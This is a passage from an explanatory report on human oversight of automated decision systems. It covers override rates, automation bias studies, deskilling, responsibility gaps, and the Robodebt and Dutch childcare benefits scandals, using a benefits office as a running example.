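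Radiologists in the MASAI trial were free to disagree with the software, and often did. The software flagged about the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were told to call those women back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' final say with keeping false alarms low.

Managers should check each caseworker's override rate, since someone who never disagrees with the system may not be reading the files. But the rate doesn't show whether the caseworker or the system is right, so an unusual rate is a reason to reread some of the caseworker's cases, not to discipline them.

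A useful record shows which documents the caseworker looked at, what they decided and why. It helps the office answer an appeal. Together, the records can also reveal faults that a single case would not. Suppose caseworkers override 60 refusals in a month, and 35 of the records give the reason "job ended after the tax year". The system is probably making the same mistake in claims that nobody reviewed. The office should then use more recent income data for everyone and recheck earlier refusals that relied on the old figures.

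The office should check overrides before developers use them to retrain the system. If two caseworkers treat the same evidence differently, the system will learn from both, and their disagreement will affect thousands of later decisions.

### Three layers of oversight

A caseworker can correct one claim but can't change the data source, so someone else has to act when errors recur across claims. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into three layers, which they illustrate with AI that examines head CT scans for bleeding. The tool highlights suspicious areas, estimates the probability of a bleed and moves urgent scans up the queue.

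| Layer | In the hospital | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: individual outputs | A radiologist checks the scan and overrides a false alarm | A caseworker corrects a refusal before the letter goes out |
| Systemic: patterns over time | Senior radiologists and safety staff look for recurring errors, and can restrict, retrain or suspend the tool | An analyst and a supervisor study overrides and appeals, and can change the data or stop refusals |
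| Compliance: legal and contractual duties | Compliance officers and regulators check that the hospital uses the tool as approved, and can order its withdrawal | A compliance officer checks legal safeguards, and the data protection authority can investigate |

The layers depend on each other. Suppose a radiologist notices that the tool has mistaken a harmless calcium deposit for blood. She corrects the patient's report and tells the safety team. The team finds that such false alarms doubled after the hospital bought a new scanner. The clinical lead suspends the tool for scans from that machine and informs the vendor, while the compliance officer checks whether the hospital must report the fault to a regulator.

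Missed bleeds are harder to find than false alarms. If the tool gives a scan a low probability of a bleed, the scan waits longer, and a tired radiologist may find the low figure reassuring. The safety team can find missed bleeds only by comparing the tool's results with what doctors later learned about the patients. The benefits office has the same difficulty with claimants who are wrongly refused and never appeal, which is another reason to sample refusals at random.

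Dividing the work also creates gaps. A radiologist may assume that the safety team already knows about a fault, while the safety team takes the lack of reports as a sign that the system is working. Each kind of report therefore needs a named recipient and a deadline for a reply.

### Who checks the reviewers?

Reviewers make mistakes too, and some have reasons to look away from a problem. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes dealing with this through "institutionalised distrust". The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can reasonably trust democracies because democracies build in distrust, through regular elections, independent courts and limits on each institution's power. Laux derives six principles for overseers, which the benefits office could apply as follows:

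- *Justification.* The office tests whether its caseworkers improve decisions before it relies on them.
- *Periodical mandates.* It changes its outside auditors every few years, so that they have less reason to please the office in the hope of another contract.
- *Collective decisions.* Two caseworkers separately decide the same 50 claims each month, and a third settles any disagreement. This adds about 17 hours of work.
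- *Limited powers.* Auditors can report bad reviews but can't decide claims, and caseworkers can't audit their own work.
- *Accountability.* Appeals go to people who had no part in the original decision and can reverse it.
- *Transparency.* The office publishes its override rates and test results, and discloses any AI that helps the reviewers.

The principles can conflict. New auditors are more independent but know less about the system, so replacing them too often would make the audits worse. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes instead of correcting them, particularly if a junior caseworker knows what a senior one has decided. Laux expects the principles to work more reliably against bad incentives than against lack of skill. That seems right, because rotation and publicity can discourage auditors from ignoring a fault but can't help them understand it.

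The office can avoid an endless series of checkers, each watching the one below, by having people with different interests check each other. A refused claimant has a strong reason to expose a bad review, and a court doesn't depend on the office for contracts.

### Rehearsing the stop

The office should decide in advance which decisions will halt when it stops the system. If they all halt, correct payments stop too, and tenants who did nothing wrong may fall behind with their rent. Holding refusals while approvals continue would be safer, unless the fault also affects approvals.

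Oversight also needs people who can take over when the software fails. In the MASAI trial, the software failed to analyse 342 scans, and those women got ordinary double reading. That was easy because radiologists were still double-reading scans for the other half of the trial. A screening programme that has cut its readings by 44% might not have enough radiologists to return to double reading for long.

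The benefits office would run short of staff much sooner. A one-week pause in automatic refusals would leave 750 claims for people to decide, or 250 hours of work. The three caseworkers have 105 hours a week between them, so even if they dropped everything else, the office would have to borrow five people. If the whole system failed, the office would need 24 caseworkers, 21 more than it employs.

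The office can test these plans by rehearsing them on an ordinary day. The supervisor announces a simulated fault, and the office times how long it takes to hold the day's refusals. It should repeat the exercise when the supervisor is on leave, to check that someone else has the authority and the password. It may also find that the stop button holds new letters but not those already waiting at the printing company.

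## Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a system's mistakes, but they miss many others and change some correct decisions. In experiments, people who work with an AI system usually do better than people who work alone. On average, though, they do worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. Equally careful review can therefore improve the results of a poor system and worsen those of a good one.

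### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. Reviewers correct a share *d* of the wrong decisions and spoil a share *f* of the right ones. As a share of all decisions, the errors they remove come to:

*e·d − (1 − e)·f*

The first term counts corrections and the second counts new mistakes, so a negative result means review added more errors than it corrected. Suppose the benefits office has people review all 10,000 monthly claims, and they correct half of the wrong decisions.

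| Wrong decisions by the system | Share of right decisions spoiled | Errors corrected | Errors added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (*e* = 5%) | 1% | 250 | 95 | 155 fewer errors |
| 500 (*e* = 5%) | 3% | 250 | 285 | 35 more errors |
| 100 (*e* = 1%) | 1% | 50 | 99 | 49 more errors |

The reviewers in the top and bottom rows are equally good, but a system that is right 99% of the time gives them 9,900 chances to spoil a good decision and only 100 to correct a bad one.

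Review corrects as many errors as it introduces when *d* / *f* equals (1 − *e*) / *e*. At an error rate of 5%, this ratio is 19 to 1, as it was for the office's refusals. It rises to 99 to 1 at an error rate of 1%, and to 999 to 1 at 0.1%. If reviewers are equally likely to disagree with the system whether it is right or wrong, *d* equals *f*, and review improves results only when the system is wrong more than half the time.

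Accurate systems may also make *d* smaller. The mistakes that remain after years of improvement are probably the less obvious ones, and a caseworker who has seen 300 correct decisions in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

An accurate system may still need reviewers. Selective review raises *e* among the cases that people see, which makes the sum more favourable, and giving wrong refusals more weight than wrong payments can do the same. But an office needs estimates of all three shares, and most research on human review is about *d* and *f*.

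### Trusting the system too much or too little

Automation bias lowers *d*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, describes two kinds of error it leads to. People commit an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a caseworker confirms a refusal based on a stranger's salary. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. The Straits Times mentions a test at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

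Psychologists studied the bias in aircraft cockpits long before modern AI. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, raises *f*, because people who distrust a system also reject its correct decisions. The same caseworker can have both problems, for instance by following the system on claims she finds hard and overruling it on claims she feels sure about.

### What studies had found by the end of 2024

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared 41 policy documents with research on how people use algorithms. Twenty of the policies restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people could not reliably do the job that any of the three kinds of policy gave them. Algorithmic advice often made people's predictions more accurate, but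 people were usually wrong when they departed from it. The seven stricter policies did not define meaningful oversight. They mainly required that people have authority to override the algorithm, but people already had that authority in most high-stakes settings, and it had not improved results.

Green's second objection was that such policies give a false sense of security, so agencies adopt algorithms they would otherwise have examined more closely. The article included no new experiment, and Green acknowledged evidence on the other side. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores reports of child neglect and abuse, an evaluation found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

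Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experiments. On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Adding people made results worse when the AI was better alone, as Wilson and colleagues noted, but when people were better alone, the combination did better than either. This pattern is expected from the formula, since a stronger system leaves reviewers less to correct.

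*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so most of what it could have contributed was lost when doctors used it.

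Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Real screening software would seldom be wrong this often, so the results show how easily wrong advice can mislead a radiologist but do not predict how many patients it would harm.

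### Can people correct a discriminatory system?

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice from AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if they chose well.

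A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned the last group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Those who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the bias against men but not the one against Italians. With the generic AI, people discriminated against both women and Italians, despite the warning.

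Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as algorithm aversion. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Both findings can be true because advice that people mostly ignore can still shift thousands of decisions in the same direction. An employer that checked only how often its staff disagreed with the software would have found plenty of independent judgement and missed the discrimination.

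The conclusion that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own prejudices is less certain. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as with none. The experiment also had only a few euros at stake, and no real job or loan. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving such staff data on their own performance and possible biases.

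### What newer experiments add

Most of the older experiments used systems that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the new review covered 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier one.

| Comparison | Earlier review (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
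|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |

If results follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. A *g* of −0.35 means that the average combination of person and AI does worse than about 64% of results from the better of the two alone. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself, and results varied widely between experiments. An office also can't choose the better of the two until it has tested both. In many of the experiments, people used AI to do a task rather than checking a finished decision.

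The experiments on "cognitive surrender" come closer to that kind of checking. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, use the term in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

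In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly set it to give the tempting wrong answer on about half of the puzzles, chosen at random. People consulted it a little over half the time, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Participants without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Access to it also raised people's confidence by about 12 percentage points, even though it was often wrong.

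Participants who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test did so less often. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were a clean demonstration using structured puzzles, not a complete account of how people use AI. The participants were not trained reviewers, and nobody had made them responsible for catching mistakes. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) adds that deferring to AI can be rational when it is more accurate.

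Physicians were harder to mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. After answering, the physicians saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

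That is a clear gain over doctors alone, but the same counts show how the doctors would have done as reviewers of the model. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, and the doctors' final answer was right in 31 of those, so *d* was 34%. The model was right in the other 644, and the doctors' final answer was wrong in 67 of those, so *f* was 10%. The doctors' final answers contained 128 errors, 36 more than the model's. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors because they were answering exam-style questions and had no patient to examine.

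A smaller loss appeared in pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. This is an automation bias rate of about 7%. The rate would be higher if it excluded cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, since the AI could not have misled anyone in those cases.

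Evidence from working clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing a patient. The researchers could hardly tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors who received no assessment, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot. But the notes do not show whether the doctors noticed when the chatbot was wrong.

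### What override rates can and can't show

Field data on how often officials depart from a score are scarce, and Wilson and colleagues call for surveys to measure this. In studies that Green collected, London police using live facial recognition believed the computer's matches about three times as often as the matches were right, while US judges regularly overrode risk scores, often to detain defendants whom the score recommended releasing. The judges also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. They were using their discretion, but their frequent overrides did not improve the decisions.

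A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. The rate equals *e·d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*, so it mixes good overrides with bad ones. Three offices could each decide 10,000 claims and override 300 of them:

| Office | Wrong decisions before review | What reviewers do | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | Correct all of them and change nothing else | 0 |
| B | 1,000 | Correct 300 and change nothing else | 700 |
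| C | 500 | Change 3% of all claims at random | 770 |

All three offices have an override rate of 3%. Office A has perfect reviewers, office B has cautious reviewers who miss most errors, and office C would do better without reviewers. If office A's system improved until only ten decisions a month were wrong, its perfect reviewers would override 0.1% of claims and would seem to be approving decisions without checking them.

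The override rate is more informative when an office has a separate estimate of how often the system is wrong. If a random sample shows that 10% of refusals are wrong and caseworkers override 1% of all refusals, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors. A low rate among the Polish employment advisers would have been a bad sign, because some of their managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The same rate would be less worrying in an office where caseworkers open every file, spend twenty minutes on it and reach the same decisions as colleagues who judged the same claims without seeing the system's answer.

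Some decisions have no agreed right answer, as in the hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier. In such cases, comparing reviewers who see the system's answer with reviewers who don't would show how much the system influences them, but not whether the influence is good.

### What helps reviewers catch mistakes

More time helps people think, but it may not make them more sceptical. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced the share of puzzles that people with the chatbot solved from 52% to 39%, but there was no reliable sign that it changed how well they told good advice from bad. In the pathology experiment, time pressure made the experts' estimates less accurate but left the rate of automation bias at about 7%. A caseworker needs more than two minutes to read the file, but once they have enough time, doubling it would not necessarily double the errors they catch.

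*An independent first judgement* has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before they saw it. But the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all wrote down their own answer first, and they still gave it up in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the model was wrong.

*Feedback and rewards* produced the most encouraging result for puzzles. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and only 8% of its right answers, compared with 12%, so both *d* and *f* improved. Even so, these participants could have beaten the chatbot's answers only if it was wrong on more than about 16% of the puzzles they asked it about. The experiment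 changed pay and feedback together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

Caseworkers rarely get such feedback, because nobody tells them which confirmed refusals were wrong. *Planted known errors*, like the hidden refusals in the compliance test, could supply it if the office later told caseworkers which ones they had missed. There is reason to expect this to work, because older research on automation found that people monitor a machine more closely when its reliability varies than when it stays constant, and planted errors would give bored reviewers something to find. But this is an inference from cockpit simulations and puzzles, and there is a stronger case for using planted errors to measure *d* than to raise it. The office would also have to make sure no planted refusal reached a real claimant.

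Better information can help reviewers or mislead them. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more from an AI that explained its answers. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not solve the problem.

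Sources have the same double effect. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who were wrong when the model was right adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% if they thought none did. When the doctors were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and doctors who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to think its sources supported it. Still, a list of references that looks relevant could make a wrong refusal harder to catch. A caseworker would learn more from seeing the tax record, with its date in large type, next to the dismissal letter.

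Correcting the system should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Because people were randomly assigned, the evidence is fairly strong for simple tasks. It supports removing the long override form from the benefits office.

Reviewers also need a way to say that they can't tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that this effect held even when the advice was wrong and people had a reason to be accurate. Caseworkers might therefore not use an "unsure" button that sends the claim to a colleague unless managers make clear that they expect them to use it.

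Finally, an office could give people and software different parts of the job instead of having one check the other. In the benefits office, software could add up the income while a caseworker decides whether a letter proves that a job ended. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that divided the work this way, including when they compared the combination with the better of the person or the software alone. The finding is exploratory, because these experiments may differ from the others in other ways. But it fits the formula, since caseworkers who do not recheck the sums cannot introduce errors into them.

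### Reviewers who lose the skill to check

Besides automation bias, which affects how people respond to a system's answer, reviewers can lose the skill to work without the system, and this loss may take years to show. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can become worse at diagnosis when they work unaided. A doctor who is less able to find a growth alone is also less likely to notice one that the software has missed. In studies of working clinics, however, lost skill is hard to separate from other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

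The evidence from education is less direct. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students who used generative AI spent less time on maths problems and retained less knowledge. The paper contrasts generative AI with calculators and spreadsheets, which took over narrow tasks and left the reasoning to the student. In a benefits office, new recruits could fail to gain a skill, as the students did, while experienced caseworkers, like the doctors, already have skills they could lose.

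Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and The Straits Times reports that they encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally. Caseworkers get similar practice from the randomly selected refusals they decide without seeing the system's answer, but nobody has established how many a month would be enough.

Reviewers' skill matters more as the software improves. Suppose the benefits system's error rate falls from 5% to 2% over five years, while caseworkers, who now get less practice, go from correcting 50% of wrong decisions to correcting 40%. Throughout, they wrongly overturn 1% of the right ones. At the start, reviewing all 10,000 claims removes a net 155 errors a month. Five years later, caseworkers correct 80 errors a month but introduce 98, so review adds a net 18. The office would not notice this from its workload or its override rate, which would have fallen from about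 3.5% to 1.8%, as expected when a system improves.

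## Who answers for a decision that a machine made and a person approved?

Even a well-run benefits office will send out some wrong refusals that a caseworker approved. Suppose the man who lost his job in March receives one, falls behind with his rent and loses his home. Asking who is responsible could mean asking who deserves blame, who must explain the refusal, who must compensate him, or who must stop it from happening again. These may be different people, even in different organisations.

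### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody deserves blame. People are normally responsible only for what they know about and can control. With an ordinary product, the operating instructions determine what the user controls and what the manufacturer controls. A user who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

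A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement, because its maker cannot foresee what it will learn and its user cannot control it. Matthias imagined a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Blaming the lift would be pointless, because punishment can neither hurt nor reform it.

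Matthias considered having a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it, but dismissed the idea because the machine would be unnecessary if an expert were always there. One of his examples was software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. A benefits office, however, has caseworkers and can ask one to approve each refusal. But a caseworker who can't tell wrong refusals from right ones has little more control than the lift's owner.

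An obvious objection is that the office can predict its error rate even if it can't predict individual errors. If its samples show that 5% of refusals are wrong and it carries on, it has chosen to accept those mistakes. Matthias replied that such statistics do not guarantee against errors, and so do not settle who is responsible for one. That is a fair point about blame, because nobody decided to refuse this particular man wrongly, but a much weaker one about compensation. If an office knowingly accepts 150 wrong refusals a month, the law can make it pay for them, whether or not anyone was at fault. Matthias noted that societies already share the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

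### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, in which the person closest to a failure takes too much of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a system is blamed when the whole system fails, which protects the system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators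 had made serious mistakes, but the designers had not given them the reading they needed, and the managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

The hurried benefits clerk, who approves refusals without seeing the tax record, is in a similar position. The clerk is the easiest person to blame because their name is on the refusal. The Straits Times warns that blaming the final decision-maker may be unfair and may not lead to structural remedies. If the office disciplines the clerk but doesn't change what the screen shows, the next clerk won't see the tax record either.

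But it is fair to blame a caseworker who had the knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome and approved the refusal without opening the man's dismissal letter.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, but Crick applies the conditions to human oversight in general. Both conditions concern the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules, so an organisation can't meet them just by placing a person next to the machine.

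*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. If the facts changed in a way that mattered to those reasons, the outcome would change too. A system can get most cases right and still fail this test. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefits system makes a similar mistake because it responds to last year's tax record instead of present need, so its decision stays the same when the man loses his job.

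The reasons may be those of the legislators who created housing support rather than the clerk's own, so a fully automatic system could meet the tracking condition if it responded properly to current income and hardship. A system could also track bad reasons, such as a commander's wish to carry out an unlawful attack. The two philosophers therefore treat meaningful control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

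*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose the engineers know that the tax data are up to a year old but assume that caseworkers will catch the resulting errors. The clerk knows that people will hold her responsible for the refusals, but nobody has told her how old the data are. Tracing fails because no one person understands everything necessary, even though the engineers and the clerk do between them.

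The hurried clerk's office meets neither condition. Giving the clerk the file and twenty minutes would help with tracking, because the dismissal letter could then change the result. Tracing would still fail until somebody told her about the old data, or until a manager who knew about the data accepted responsibility for the refusals.

Responsibility can also lie with someone who acted earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink. Likewise, the managers who gave the clerk two minutes per claim are responsible for what she could not notice in that time. The clerk also has a duty to check whether her working conditions let her do the job, and to report it if they don't. Once she does, much of the responsibility moves to whoever ignores the report.

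### Robodebt, 2015–2019

Australia's Robodebt scheme did enormous harm without using machine learning. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services developed it as a 2015 budget measure to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. It began as a pilot that year. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that by the run-up to Christmas 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week.

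The scheme relied on income averaging, which *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) identifies as flawed and illegal. The software divided a person's annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt.

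Murray and colleagues point out that the Robodebt scheme largely replaced human oversight and judgement with automated decisions. The Conversation's *Two former federal departmental heads breached public service code 25 times* reports the public service commissioner's finding that senior officials did not listen when front-line and junior staff raised concerns. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that the letters people received did not explain the basis of their debts, which made the debts very hard to challenge.

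In 2019, a court ruled that the Robodebt scheme's method was unlawful. Jones's *Fearful and forceless* reports that the scheme had by then raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people, which averages about A$4,000 each. The government's statement, Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Some victims went without food, and some took their own lives.

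The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". A separate investigation found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times. Two former department heads accounted for 25 of the breaches but faced no penalty because they had left the service. The sanctions recommended for the four people still in the service included reprimands, fines and demotions.

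The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It later reversed that decision and in March 2026 found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* describes how one intentionally misled another department in 2015, while the proposal for Cabinet was being prepared, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either person to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

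Robodebt fits neither theory neatly. There was no responsibility gap of Matthias's kind, because anyone who worked through a few examples could predict averaging's mistakes. For four years the moral crumple zone was the welfare recipients, not front-line staff, because recipients had to disprove debts that the government had miscalculated. Robodebt is also awkward for the tracing condition, because somebody in a position to understand a system may still not act. One department head restarted averaging in August 2017 when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts might be wrong.

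The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under it, people would have a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation, and experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted the commission's recommendations at least in principle, but it promised only to consider action on these two, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported.

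Australia still had no such law in November 2026, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a report by the Vietnamese news outlet Tin Tức. In September, the member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and guarantee a right to request a review. The report also describes a government tool that sets older people's level of home care. The tool often underestimates their needs, and assessors are not allowed to correct its mistakes.

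### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications and send the highest-scoring ones to officials for a manual check. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

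Human officials therefore reviewed the suspicious applications, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that they received no information about why the model had given a high score. They knew to look for faults, but not whether the suspicion had any basis.

A fault often had extreme consequences. If parents could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs themselves, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €15,000 and lacked proof of a €300 payment might have to return the full €15,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Parents who appealed could therefore lose even before a human judge with full power to overturn the decision, because the judges believed that the law did not allow a proportionate repayment.

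In December 2020, a parliamentary committee of inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, a report that criticised the tax authority, ministers, the parliament that had passed the law and the courts that had applied it. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, although its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. In the same month as the resignation, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

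The state promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent and has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, so the minimum payments alone exceed €1.2 billion. A 2020 law change allowed the authority to consider hardship and proportion. The government opened a public register of its algorithms in December 2022, and the data protection authority began coordinating algorithm supervision in 2023. Of these measures, the rule on proportion probably matters most for a family with €300 of missing receipts, since a fairer risk model would only have changed which families faced ruin.

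### Making an organisation answer

The simplest remedy is to make the organisation liable for wrong decisions, whoever approved them. It chose the system, set the workload and can afford to pay. Liability also gives it a financial reason to improve. Suppose the benefits office spends 200 hours a month reviewing 600 well-chosen refusals and corrects 60 wrong ones. If each would have cost €2,000 in compensation, the review saves €120,000, or €600 an hour. But if only one in twenty wrongly refused people ever claims compensation, the saving falls to €30 an hour, which may not cover a caseworker's wages. Liability therefore works poorly unless people learn why they were refused and can easily challenge the decision.

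Financial liability also works less well on governments than on companies. When the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data, the fine moved public money from one part of the state to another. Robodebt has cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is more than the unlawful debts the scheme raised, but taxpayers bore the cost rather than the officials who ran the scheme.

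Naming a senior owner for each system addresses that weakness. The owner would have to know the system's main faults and accept responsibility for its results, as tracing requires. They would also need the budget and authority to change the data or stop the refusals. Otherwise, the blame would only move to a more senior person who still lacked control. Penalties also have to apply to people who have left. The Royal Commission recommended that the public service commissioner be able to investigate former agency heads, and that the law allow disciplinary declarations against them.

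Records help to establish who knew what. The Royal Commission wanted standards for documenting important decisions, and it wanted agencies to record why they left legal advice in draft form. If the benefits office's log shows only the clerk's name and the word "approved", she will appear to be at fault. If it also shows that she had two minutes and no tax record, and that she complained about this in May, the fault appears to lie with her managers. The office should therefore record the conditions of each review as well as its result, and let an outside auditor read the record.

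Compensation matters most to the people harmed, but it comes late. Robodebt's first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026 for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first payments to people who chose an individual assessment in mid-2028, by which time some claimants will have waited more than a decade.

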